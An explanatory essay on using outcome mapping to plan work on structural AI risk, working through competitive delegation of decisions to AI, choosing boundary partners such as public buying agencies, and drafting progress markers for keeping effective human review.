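# Outcome mapping for structural AI risk: turning a diagnosis into behavior that named actors can change

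## What outcome mapping counts as success, and what structural AI risk is

Outcome mapping is a method for planning, monitoring and evaluating programs that aim for social change. It comes from international development, where aid agencies and charities pay for work on problems such as poor harvests or unsafe water. The people running a program that uses the method still want better harvests or cleaner water, but they judge the program's success by whether the people and organizations they work with directly change their behavior.

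Structural AI risk arises from how artificial intelligence changes the incentives and relations among companies, governments and other actors, rather than from one person's misuse or one system's failure. Researchers have mostly described how whole societies might gradually come to harm. People who want to act on these descriptions can use outcome mapping to decide whom to approach and what to ask of them. No one appears to have published an outcome map of structural AI risk.

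### Where the method came from

Barry Kibel, of the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation, developed an approach called Outcome Engineering to help social service agencies in the United States report to their funders and improve their work at the same time. The evaluation unit of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public corporation that supports research in developing countries, then adapted the approach with him. The main change was to follow groups, organizations and networks instead of individual clients. Earl and Carden's *Outcome Mapping* (1999), a draft manual for IDRC, had ten steps in four parts. Practitioners still cite the 2001 version, Earl, Carden and Smutylo's *Outcome Mapping*, which has twelve steps in three stages. By 2001, a rural foundation in Senegal, a development project in Nagaland in India and a forestry network in Canada had tried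 the method.

Outcome mapping rests on the premise that social, policy and systems changes depend on changes in human behavior. Its community of practitioners put this premise first among its principles in *20 years of Outcome Mapping* (2021).

### Outcomes, boundary partners and spheres

Earl and colleagues use "outcome" to mean only a change in how a program's direct partners act or relate to others. These partners can be individuals, groups or whole organizations. Cleaner water and less poverty are changes in the state of the world, so they don't count as outcomes. Development writers call such a change an impact if it is large and lasting.

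Their example is a program that gives communities water filters. Evaluators would traditionally count the filters and measure the contaminants before and after. But water stays clean only if someone keeps it clean, and water that tests clean a month after installation may not be clean a year later if nobody has changed a filter. Earl and colleagues would therefore ask whether the people responsible for the water have the right tools and skills, and whether they test the water, change the filters and bring in experts when they need to.

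A program's boundary partners are the people whose behavior it hopes to change. The program deals with them directly and expects some chance to influence them, but it does not control them. Earl and colleagues describe the program as standing on the boundary of its partners' world. A program may also need allies it does not try to change, such as other funders, and the method lists these separately as strategic partners.

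Earl and colleagues write of a program's "sphere of influence". BetterEvaluation's *Outcome Mapping*, a reference page for evaluators, places that sphere between a sphere of control and a sphere of concern. CISU's *Outcome Mapping*, a tool paper from a Danish civil-society association, calls the outermost sphere "interest" and matches the three spheres to outputs (what a project itself produces), outcomes and impact. To illustrate the division, suppose a policy institute with a staff of five has 36 months of funding to work on structural AI risk.

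| Sphere | What lies in it | In the invented program |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The program's own resources and activities | Five people's time, the budget, the workshops they run and the guidance they write |
| Influence | What boundary partners do | The conduct of 25 public buying agencies, 12 deployers (organizations that use AI systems in their own work or services), 3 professional bodies and staff at 2 AI developers |
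| Interest or concern | Long-term changes beyond the program's direct reach | Whether people keep effective influence over consequential decisions |

The institute can cancel a workshop, but it can only try to persuade a buying agency to rewrite a contract, and it has no direct control over the end state in the bottom row.

Because partners decide for themselves, a program can claim only to have contributed to what they do. BetterEvaluation explains that several factors always combine to produce a change, so no program is ever the sole cause. Earl and colleagues go further and say that the method assumes a contribution and never tries to attribute the change to the program. Declining to attribute is sensible, but assuming a contribution is too generous, since it would let a program take some credit for anything its partners did during the program. A program should support its contribution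 claim with reasons that a skeptical reader can check.

### The case against measuring impact

Donors usually ask for impact. To demonstrate it, an evaluator has to isolate the factors that produced an improvement and trace them to one agency's activities. Earl and colleagues found few good examples of this.

Part of the difficulty is that a program works alongside other donors, government departments and local groups, and that politics, the economy and the environment also affect the result. IDRC faced this problem itself because it funded research, which improves lives "via long, busy, discontinuous pathways". Earl and colleagues judged that tracing those pathways was unreliable at best and impossible at worst.

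Success makes the problem worse. At the start, the outside program decides almost everything, including the budget, design, partners, place and timing. Once money flows and activities begin, local people become more active. If things go well, they take over the planning and the decisions, which they have to do because benefits that depend on the program are unlikely to outlast it. So by the time impact arrives, the program's influence is low and still falling, and if it could truthfully claim most of the credit at that point, it would have failed to hand over.

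Funding cycles also distort the choice of goals. Programs run for a few years, but their impact may come after they close and may later fade for unrelated reasons. Staff who must show results before the money runs out have good reason to choose small, safe goals.

Earl and colleagues therefore want donors to hold programs accountable for progress toward impact and for improving their work, but not for impact itself. Smutylo (2001), in *Crouching Impact, Hidden Attribution*, calls the higher goal a "guiding beacon" that keeps a program's strategies pointed in the right direction. The drawback, which the manual acknowledges, is that the link between a program's results and the desired impact becomes "rational, not empirical". Staff argue that the new behavior ought to improve the world, but they do not measure whether it has.

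The argument is a good reason not to assign credit for impact, but a much weaker reason to ignore the end state, since somebody still has to test the water. Earl and colleagues accept this and offer their method as a supplement to evaluations of people's conditions. Their concession is worth noting because a research funder had an obvious interest in a standard that research programs could meet.

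In practice, the work begins with a design workshop of about three days. In the first stage, intentional design, staff write down their vision of a better world and their own part in it, and name their boundary partners. For each type of partner, they describe how it would behave if the program fully succeeded (the outcome challenge) and list observable behaviors on the way there (progress markers). They also plan how to influence each partner and how to run their own organization. In the second stage, monitoring, staff keep journals, based largely on self-assessment, of what partners did, what the program did and how well it functioned. In the third stage, they choose a few questions for evaluators to study in depth.

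Outcome mapping doesn't help a program choose its problem. Earl and colleagues say that staff should settle their strategic direction before they start. A program on AI therefore needs to get its diagnosis elsewhere, and if that diagnosis is bad, even a careful outcome map will be aimed at the wrong thing.

### Risk from structure

In early 2019, analysts commonly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They proposed a third, structural perspective, which considers the incentives and environment that made that step likely.

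Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this pressure helped to bring on the war and widen it. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates how a technology could contribute to harm without being misused or malfunctioning.

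They also looked at how existing structures affect AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident in the ordinary sense, but it also had structural causes, so the three labels are better treated as places to look for causes than as separate categories.

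Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently, which is awkward for anyone who plans to change behavior. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope grew so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. A method that works partner by partner might then achieve real outcomes without changing the conditions that create the risk. But their own remedy is "shifting people's behavior in a coordinated way" through shared norms and institutions. On that view, how many actors change, and whether they change together, matters more than how thoroughly any one of them changes.

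### Gradual disempowerment and competitive delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent diagnosis of this type. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests tolerably well, and that people help to keep them that way by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible cause matters more. Pay for labor has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and recruits its police and soldiers from among them cannot neglect them completely.

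If AI systems come to do most of the work and thinking, that need fades, and so does the pressure to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. They also don't expect one social system to make up for the failure of another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy things, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The process could end with humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe. This could happen without any AI system plotting or malfunctioning. In milder versions, people might be richer than today but have less and less say.

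Competitive delegation is one mechanism within this argument that is narrow enough for a small program to work on. Organizations hand decisions to AI and cut human review because rivals who do so gain an advantage. In a hypothetical example, two insurers have staff check every claim that an AI system proposes to refuse.

1. The system improves until the checkers seldom change its proposals. Their wages and the delay they cause stay the same.
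2. One insurer cuts the checks to a small sample. It now settles claims faster and lowers its prices.
3. Customers move. Managers at the other insurer may still believe in full checks, but they have less income to pay for them.
4. The second insurer cuts its checks too. The first has lost its advantage, yet it would fall behind if it brought the checks back alone.
5. Fewer people train as claims assessors, since the job seems to have no future, and both firms would now struggle to rebuild what they cut.

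Both insurers might have preferred a market in which everyone kept the checks. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that firms with strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. They think states face the same pressure in defense and administration. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

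This is a forecast from incentives, not a finding about firms that have already lost business by keeping review. The second step also assumes that cutting the checks saves money, which is true only if the extra mistakes cost the insurer less than the checkers did. Where a wrongful refusal brings a lawsuit, a lost contract or a lost license, keeping the checks may be more profitable. Courts, customers and professional bodies can raise the cost of a mistake, so they partly determine how strongly competition pushes firms toward delegation.

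### A criticism of the gradual scenarios

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, disputes the wider story. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines Kulveit and colleagues together with a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and finds both technologically deterministic. In both, the technology advances and society mostly receives the effects, and all the feedback makes the danger worse. Society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although the history of technology is full of conflict, resistance and reversals. People also respond to what they believe is happening. An expectation of disempowerment could set off movements and laws that change its course, just as depositors who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

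The charge is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that economic power would bring political and cultural influence, and that attempts to use one system to restrain another can backfire, though they say intervention is still possible. But they treat opposition mainly as something the incentives will weaken, and they do not work out when it might win, which is a real gap that Jedlička has found. The criticism does not refute competitive delegation as a mechanism, but it makes the final result much less certain.

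A program that works on behavior has to side partly with Jedlička, because there is little point in choosing partners if incentives always overwhelm the people who resist them.

### What the diagnoses leave out

Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring the loss of human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of humans, and learning how to align whole societies of people and machines. Their suggestions include rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and faster democratic processes. They seldom say which organization should start, or what its staff would do differently next month.

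Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, are similarly general. They treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system in which small failures can cascade. They advise policymakers in general to intervene early and at scale, keep adapting, and set risk thresholds that suit such systems. They also warn that manual human oversight may not work at the scale required, which is a problem for any program meant to preserve that oversight.

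A diagnosis can be this general, but a program with five staff needs something more specific. According to ODI's *Outcome Mapping* (2009), a briefing from a British development think tank, users of the method define the problem, the aims and the signs of success in terms of what actors do. The program would therefore have to replace "Human influence is declining" with a statement like "Agencies buy systems for deciding benefit claims without asking who can overrule them," which also suggests whom to talk to.

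Restating the proposal for mandatory human oversight changes what an evaluator would measure. Review is effective when a person has the time, the information and the authority to refuse or change what an AI system proposes. Counting the agencies that have an oversight policy would not measure this, because a reviewer with a few seconds per case, or with no authority to refuse, satisfies such a policy and protects nobody. To find out whether an agency has effective review, the invented institute would ask how many cases each reviewer handles in a day, what the reviewer sees besides the system's recommendation, when someone last overruled the system, and what happened to that person afterwards. Procurement officers, managers and reviewers can answer those questions, and a small institute can get a meeting with all of them.

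## From a diagnosis to a list of boundary partners

Staff should check how well outcome mapping suits their program before they book a workshop. Earl and colleagues require that the program have a settled direction and that staff can name the people or organizations whose behavior they hope to influence. "Society" and "the AI industry" are too vague. If a program is so broad that staff can't tell whose behavior would change, it needs to be split. Earl and colleagues give the example of an urban agriculture program, which could treat reusing waste water and farming in confined spaces as separate areas.

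Structural AI risk also has to be divided into narrower problems. Competitive delegation is one of these, but it could still involve armies, banks, hospitals and newsrooms. An institute that limits itself to AI systems used in deciding claims for public benefits or insurance can start listing its boundary partners by name.

Outcome mapping does not show which problem to work on or which of two approaches to the same problem is more cost-effective. A funder deciding between work on competitive delegation and work on AI-assisted cyberattacks would need other evidence.

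Outcome mapping relies on self-assessment, so before using it the institute should ask its funder whether such evidence will be credible enough. Staff should also agree on what their work is for. In a team of five, two might worry mainly about humanity losing its influence over the future, and three about people being wrongly refused benefits. All five could campaign for the same contract clause, but they would disagree about whether to keep campaigning once the refusals became accurate.

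Earl and colleagues estimate that each monitoring session takes one staff member about a day and everyone else a few hours. They say small projects rarely need this much detail. Someone who wants one agency to change one contract can skip the method. The invented institute is small, but it deals with 42 organizations, and without the method its staff would soon lose track of who had changed what.

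Much of the writing on structural AI risk would not pass this check, because its purpose is to describe a danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six catastrophic risks from an initial hazard to the final harm. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, capable AI systems come into wide use and displace human workers, who can then no longer afford basic needs. Chin does not identify who makes the decisions behind these steps. Because capable systems are largely desirable, Chin expects much of the risk management to happen later in the pathway, by managing the integration of AI into society and meeting people's needs. That conclusion is reasonable, but no particular actor is responsible for "managing the integration of AI into society."

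A description like this has no boundary partners until someone runs a program on it. The term refers to a relationship, so a hospital can be one institute's boundary partner without being another's. But a program can use a pathway to help decide where to look. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when automated selling drove US stock indices down sharply before they recovered, all within half an hour. The collapse took minutes but followed a years-long move to automated high-frequency trading. A program on that risk would have looked for partners during those years, among the people deciding what to automate. Chin also argues that many of the risks are outside AI developers' control and that working only on developers is not enough, which is a reason to look for partners elsewhere too.

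### Finding the decisions inside competitive delegation

Behavioral scientists who work on AI governance test vague proposals by asking who needs to do what differently. If the proposal is that AI development should be more transparent, one answer would be that machine-learning teams at mid-sized firms should document how they build their systems so that outside auditors can check the work. An observer could find out whether a team had done this. The test suits outcome mapping well because both focus on observable acts.

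Applying the test to competitive delegation breaks a market process down into decisions that particular people make. The four decisions below come from reasoning about the mechanism, and nobody has surveyed organizations to see how common each is.

| Decision | Who typically makes it | How competition affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an AI system that acts with less human approval | Product and safety managers at a developer, and executives for a major release | A rival already sells a system that finishes whole tasks unattended |
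| Removing a review step | An operations manager at a deployer, often with legal or risk staff | A rival settles cases faster and charges less |
| Accepting a contract without override rights | A procurement officer and the head of the service that will use the system | The vendor with the lowest price offers only its standard terms |
| Letting a professional sign unreviewed work | The professional's employer, within rules that a professional body writes | Firms that sign faster win more clients |

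Override rights are contract terms that let a buyer's staff refuse or reverse what the system proposes. A public agency that gives them up will not lose customers to a rival agency, so competition affects it less directly than it affects an insurer. But its vendors compete on price, and its ministry may compare its cost per case with that of other agencies.

People who sign AI-drafted work without reviewing it may have little choice. An accountant with ten minutes to check a long report can either sign it without a proper review or fall behind. Her employer sets her workload, and her professional body can forbid her to sign reports she hasn't reviewed, so a program would probably achieve more by working with either of them than by urging accountants to be careful.

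Review can also become ineffective without anyone deciding to remove it. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 proposed refusals a day and, two years later, checks 400. A manager could still truthfully say that a person looks at every case, but the reviewer now has about a tenth of the time for each one. An institute should therefore ask who sets the caseload as well as whether anyone removed the review.

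Some parts of competitive delegation result from the choices of people an institute could not meet with. In the example of the two insurers, thousands of customers moved to the cheaper firm, and young people stopped training as claims assessors. A program can work on how the managers respond to those choices, but the choices will still put pressure on the managers.

### Language for a vision and language for a behavior

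Political statements about AI often describe an end state. On November 30, 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The statement names no actors except nations and no act that an official could perform or refuse, so a procurement officer who agreed with it would still not know whether to sign a particular contract.

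This is acceptable in a vision, which Earl and colleagues want to be broad and inspiring enough to stay relevant for three to five years. The invented institute could adopt Burnham's sentence as its vision, though "people keep effective influence over consequential decisions" would be better, because "control" might mean only having an off switch.

Burnham's plans are also more specific than his principle. The "Manchester Compact" he wants other countries to join would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Incident reporting is close to being an observable behavior and needs only someone to report, someone to receive the reports and a deadline. Human intervention is much further from being one, because it can happen without effective review.

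### How to choose among the candidates

To choose partners, everyone in the design workshop lists the actors the program needs to work with directly. The facilitator may prompt them by asking, "On whose actions does the success of the program most depend?" The group merges the lists, asks where most of its effort and money will go, and sets aside anyone it won't have direct contact with. Contact as slight as a yearly invitation to the same reception probably wouldn't give the program a real chance to influence anyone.

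Powerful people are often left off the list at this point. Earl and colleagues imagine a rural development charity that cannot influence the Minister of Finance but can influence farmers' organizations, which can lobby the ministry. The charity therefore lists the farmers' organizations instead of the minister. Similarly, a five-person institute is unlikely to change the mind of a large AI developer's chief executive, but it can talk to procurement officers, whose contracts the developer may want, so it lists the procurement officers.

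The indirect route can fail because the farmers may decide to lobby for something else, or the minister may ignore them. The charity can then report a real outcome, because the farmers organized and lobbied, even though the ministry's policy hasn't changed. The remote actor is no less important when the charity chooses partners it can reach, so the plan should include how those partners would influence that actor.

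For this purpose, Earl and colleagues suggest sketching the boundary partners of each boundary partner. According to the Outcome Mapping Practitioner Guide's *Boundary Partners*, the sketch also helps a team decide which relationships need to shift and can provide another layer of data for monitoring. For the invented institute, the vendors are partners of the buying agencies. If an agency says that it now demands override rights, the institute can check this by asking the vendors whether they have received such a demand.

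A program rarely has more than four or five types of boundary partner, though each type can include many organizations. Organizations belong to the same type if the program wants the same change from all of them. Earl and colleagues would treat five farmers' organizations in five provinces as one type on this basis. The invented institute can treat its 25 buying agencies as one type if it wants all of them to buy systems that their staff can overrule. If ten already had good contracts but gave their reviewers no time, the institute would want a different change from those ten and might list them separately. A public hospital that both buys and uses AI could fit under two types, and the institute should place it according to which of the hospital's decisions it most wants to affect.

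A very short list may also be incomplete. If a group names only one partner, the facilitator asks whether that partner could change without support from others. For example, buying agencies might insist on override rights and then find that no vendor offers them, or that their own caseworkers fear punishment for using them.

Strategic partners, the allies a program does not try to change, go on a separate list. A national audit office that already inspects AI purchases could be one, because its reports would give procurement officers a reason to listen to the institute. If the office did not yet inspect these purchases and the institute wanted it to start, it would be a boundary partner.

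Finally, the group writes a short profile of each type, naming the people it already works with and those it needs to approach. The group can also add where they are and how willing they seem to be. Naming people is a good test of the whole exercise. If nobody can put a name under "AI developers", the institute hopes to have a partner there but doesn't have one yet.

### The most responsible actors may be out of reach

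A program could instead begin with whoever is most responsible for the risk. The best evidence on what experts think about this comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who began the study, 214 completed every round.

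The experts considered 24 risks, and for most questions they rated only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. They did this once for business as usual and once for a scenario in which governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The top level was catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

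They also rated how responsible each of seven types of actor was for addressing each risk. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- **Obligation** is how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk.
- **Capability** is how far the actor has the skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence** is how far the actor causes or contributes to the harm.

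An actor can have one kind of responsibility without another. A procurement officer may have the authority to refuse a contract but lack the technical skill to judge the system, while a university laboratory may have the skill but not the authority. The experts gave only one overall rating, from 1 to 5, so readers cannot tell which kind of responsibility they had in mind. Separate ratings, especially one for capability, would have been more useful for choosing partners.

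Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received them for most. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues say deployers had moderate to high responsibility for many risks. One expert compared the situation to social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are the better place to intervene.

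The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from "competitive dynamics" by 2030 at 16.6% under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%. With pragmatic mitigations, the figure fell to about 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study. These numbers don't measure the risk from competitive delegation, though a funding application for work on it could easily cite them as if they did. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race among AI developers or states that increases the risk that they release unsafe systems. Of the institute's four decisions, only the release of a more autonomous system fits that description well. Delegating key decisions to AI falls under a separate risk in the study, the loss of human agency and autonomy.

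The percentages are also averages of personal judgments. Only 68 of the experts listed competitive dynamics as an area of expertise, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues. The fall to 7% does not show that the risk is easy to reduce, because the experts received only a brief description of the mitigations and each may have imagined a different set of policies. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk was. The study therefore cannot fill the gap that outcome mapping leaves in setting priorities, but it is a reason to take the race among developers seriously.

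Two experts gave opposite advice on the delegation of decisions in their written comments. One held the user primarily responsible and wanted people to use better judgment when they delegate. Another raised the rating for general-purpose developers, because their designs determine how much autonomy people keep. Within organizations, the first expert's "user" is often a deployer's manager, who decides how others will work. She can choose whether to keep the review, but only within the settings the developer provides, so a program has good reason to approach both the manager and the developer.

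Comparing the study's categories with the access of the invented institute gives this result:

| Actor | Responsibility in the Delphi study | The institute's access | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives of AI developers | High to primary for nearly all risks, as part of general-purpose developers | None | Reached through buyers and through the developers' own staff |
| Staff at two AI developers | No rating separate from their employers | Regular contact with a few people | Boundary partners |
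| Legislators and regulators | High to primary for most risks, as governance actors | An occasional public consultation | Set aside for now |
| Professional bodies | Governance actors if they set standards for AI use | Regular meetings | Boundary partners |
| Deployers | Moderate to high for many risks | 12 organizations willing to meet | Boundary partners |
| Public buying agencies | No rating as buyers, though they are deployers when they use AI | Regular meetings | Boundary partners |

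So the most responsible actors and the most reachable ones only partly overlap. Part of the mismatch comes from the study's broad categories. "Government" can mean a legislature or an officer who buys software for one agency, and the institute can realistically reach only the officer.

Saeri and colleagues also point out that the developers who bear most responsibility face competitive pressure not to take precautions. Meeting with a developer's staff may therefore achieve less than changing what the developer's customers will accept.

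An institute that chooses boundary partners by access can end up working mostly with friendly organizations that have little to do with the risk. To prevent this, it could require every boundary partner either to make one of the decisions in competitive delegation or to have a plausible way of influencing someone who does. Buying agencies meet both conditions, because they accept or refuse contracts and are customers of AI companies. A university ethics center willing to co-host seminars may meet neither, in which case it should be a strategic partner at most.

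### Partners for a small institute and for a government one

The invented institute now has a list of four types, which is within the usual limit.

| Boundary partner | Decision the institute hopes to influence | Partners of that partner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 public buying agencies | Whether to accept a contract without override rights | AI vendors, caseworkers, the ministry that sets their budgets |
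| 12 deployers, including insurers | Whether to remove a review step or overload the reviewers | Their reviewers, customers and software suppliers |
| 3 professional bodies | Whether members may sign work that they have not reviewed | Individual members and their employers |
| Staff at 2 AI developers | Whether a more autonomous system is released without usable controls for human review | Their executives and business customers |

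In the last entry, the boundary partners are only the employees of these companies who work with the institute. They can raise a concern or propose a feature but usually cannot stop a release, so listing "2 AI developers" would exaggerate the institute's reach. The executives are partners of partners.

The institute also has to divide its time. Five people working for 36 months provide 180 person-months, or a little over four for each of the 42 organizations if they did nothing else. Equal shares would be a poor plan because the organizations need different amounts of work. The agencies want similar things from similar vendors, so the institute could bring many of them together, but each professional body has its own rules and would need separate work. The institute's strategic partners might include its funder, the national audit office and a union of caseworkers, which could report what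 review is like for its members.

A government AI institute that started from the same diagnosis would produce a different list. Britain's AI Security Institute can write directly to the head of government. Its director and research director sent Burnham a letter dated November 29, 2026, as Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They told him that there was no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham called for human control the day after the letter's date. The letter shows a level of access that the invented institute lacks, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the speech, which his office could have been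 planning for weeks.

A plausible list for such an institute would have four types of boundary partner:

- **Ministers and their officials**, who decide what to put into law and what to propose to other countries.
- **Safety and security teams at AI developers**, who can act on the institute's technical findings before a release.
- **Regulators**, who decide what to ask the deployers they supervise.
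- **Similar institutes abroad**, whose governments might otherwise hesitate to act alone.

The Prime Minister is hard to classify because he is, in effect, the institute's funder, and funders are usually strategic partners. But the institute wants him to do something he would not otherwise do, so he is a boundary partner.

Only AI developers appear on both lists, and even there the two institutes would probably deal with different people. The government institute could add public buying agencies, but it might achieve more by persuading one ministry to set contract terms for all of them. The small institute has to persuade the agencies separately or in groups. But it may learn more about how review works in practice, since it will be talking to the people who organize reviews.

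Neither list is permanent. The Outcome Mapping Practitioner Guide recommends reviewing partners periodically, and it treats actors who are hostile or out of reach as future partners. If the finance ministry asked the small institute to help draft standard contract terms in its second year, the ministry would move onto the list of boundary partners. With only five staff, the institute would have to decide which of its other partners would get less of its time.

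## Writing outcome challenges and progress markers, worked through for public buyers

After listing its boundary partners, a program's staff write an outcome challenge for each type of partner, then the progress markers that lead up to it. Earl and colleagues allow about 30 minutes per type for the outcome challenge and 45 for the markers, so the invented institute would need about five hours for its four types. A group that can't cover every type at once may begin with the type whose change the others depend on. The institute begins with its 25 public buying agencies, because vendors may change what they offer if enough buyers demand it.

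### The outcome challenge

An outcome challenge names the program and the partner, and then describes in the present tense what the partner does. For the buying agencies, the institute could write:

> The institute intends to see public buying agencies that settle, before inviting bids, which decisions an AI system makes and which a named official makes. They buy systems whose proposals their staff can refuse or reverse, and they give staff the time and information to do so. They check whether staff use this power, renegotiate or leave contracts that weaken it, and support one another when vendors reject their terms.

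The statement leaves out the institute's own workshops and guidance. If it described agencies that "attend training and improve their contracts", staff could claim partial success just because many people attended. The statement also combines several changes because they depend on one another. For example, override rights are of little use to a reviewer who has no time to read the file.

Earl and colleagues usually leave out quantities and completion dates as well. They worry that a program with numerical targets will choose changes that are easy to reach and count, and neglect deeper ones. A funder might fairly object that the statement doesn't distinguish between a program that changes one agency and one that changes all 25. The institute can still count agencies as it monitors them, without promising a number at the start.

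Outcome challenges should be idealistic but realistic, so everything in them should be within the partner's power. "Vendors offer override rights as standard" fails because agencies don't control vendors, and "nobody loses a benefit through an AI error" fails because it describes the state of the world. To test a draft, the facilitator asks whether a partner that did everything in it would be "well placed to contribute to the vision". If procurement officers are present, the facilitator also asks them whether the draft makes sense in their work. They might point out that they write contracts but don't decide how many cases a reviewer handles. The institute would then know that it also has to work with the heads of the services that use the systems.

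### From one statement to a graded set

Earl and colleagues frame a progress marker as the answer to three questions: "Who? Is doing what? How?" The marker "Procurement officers ask every bidder, in writing, to show how a reviewer would reverse a proposal" answers all three, while "The agency takes oversight seriously" identifies only the actor.

Staff sort the markers into three grades. "Expect to see" markers describe the least a partner should do in early response to the program, such as turning up and asking questions. "Like to see" markers describe a partner learning or acting more on its own initiative. "Love to see" markers describe a profound change and often come straight from the outcome challenge. If partners often meet the "love to see" markers early in the program, staff have set them too low.

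A set should have no more than 15 markers, because someone has to collect the evidence. With 25 agencies, 15 markers would require up to 375 judgments each time the institute reviewed progress.

Projects often depart from these rules. In *A Complementary Approach to Developing Progress Markers*, Nyangaga and Schaeffer (2011) collected 32 sets of markers from 13 projects. Each set had 7 to 19 markers, and few used the three grades. Almost all the markers described practices, rather than progressing from knowledge to attitudes to practice as Nyangaga and Schaeffer had expected. They therefore sorted the markers by whether they described learning about a change, taking part in it or making it permanent. Most belonged to the first two groups.

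The study had a small sample and covered what projects planned rather than what their partners later did, so it can't show whether graded sets work better. But sorting markers this way is a useful check on a draft. If every marker for the buying agencies were about attending, asking and reading, the institute wouldn't know how the change was supposed to last.

### How markers differ from the indicators in a logical framework

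Many donors require a logical framework, a planning table that links a program's activities to results and then to impact, with indicators to measure each step. For the institute, one indicator might be "By month 36, 20 of the 25 agencies have an oversight clause in their AI contracts." The indicator sets a target and a deadline, and the table presents the result as a consequence of what the institute did.

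A progress marker needs no target, and a date is optional. Earl and colleagues regard a single marker as a sample indicator and think the value is in the set, which describes how a change might deepen. An agency that added the clause and never looked at how reviewers worked would count as a full success in the logical framework, but would still have most of a good set of markers left to meet.

Earl and colleagues think that logical frameworks, like short funding cycles, encourage cautious goals, because staff have to link each activity causally to a measurable result. But they understate the value of targets, which outsiders can check and use to compare programs. They acknowledge that a program can use both outcome mapping and a logical framework. If the institute's funder insisted on a logical framework, staff could enter the number of agencies that met certain markers in it, though a marker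 can lose its value once it becomes a target.

### What public buyers do now

Staff need to know what agencies already do before they can grade the markers. A marker that describes current practice would record no change, and one far beyond it can't be an early response. To find out, the institute would read its own agencies' recent tenders and contracts. US federal agencies can serve as an example, though buyers in other countries work under different rules.

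The main US rule is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB). It applies to contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025 and to renewals of older contracts, but not to intelligence agencies or national security systems. OMB calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to insurance or government services. A system for deciding benefit claims would normally qualify.

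The memo's demands vary in force:

- Agencies must state in the tender, when practicable, whether they plan a high-impact use.
- Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, which the vendor should not be able to see.
- Contracts must protect the agency against lock-in, where changing vendors becomes too expensive.
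- OMB encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly.
- Agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

These terms don't establish whether a caseworker may reject the system's proposals. Contracts for high-impact uses must also comply with the minimum risk practices in a companion memo on how agencies use AI, and an officer would have to look there for rules on human review.

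In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, added its own clause for buying large language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may suspend use of a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model more biased, less safe or less accurate. The clause also covers agentic systems and overrides conflicting vendor terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

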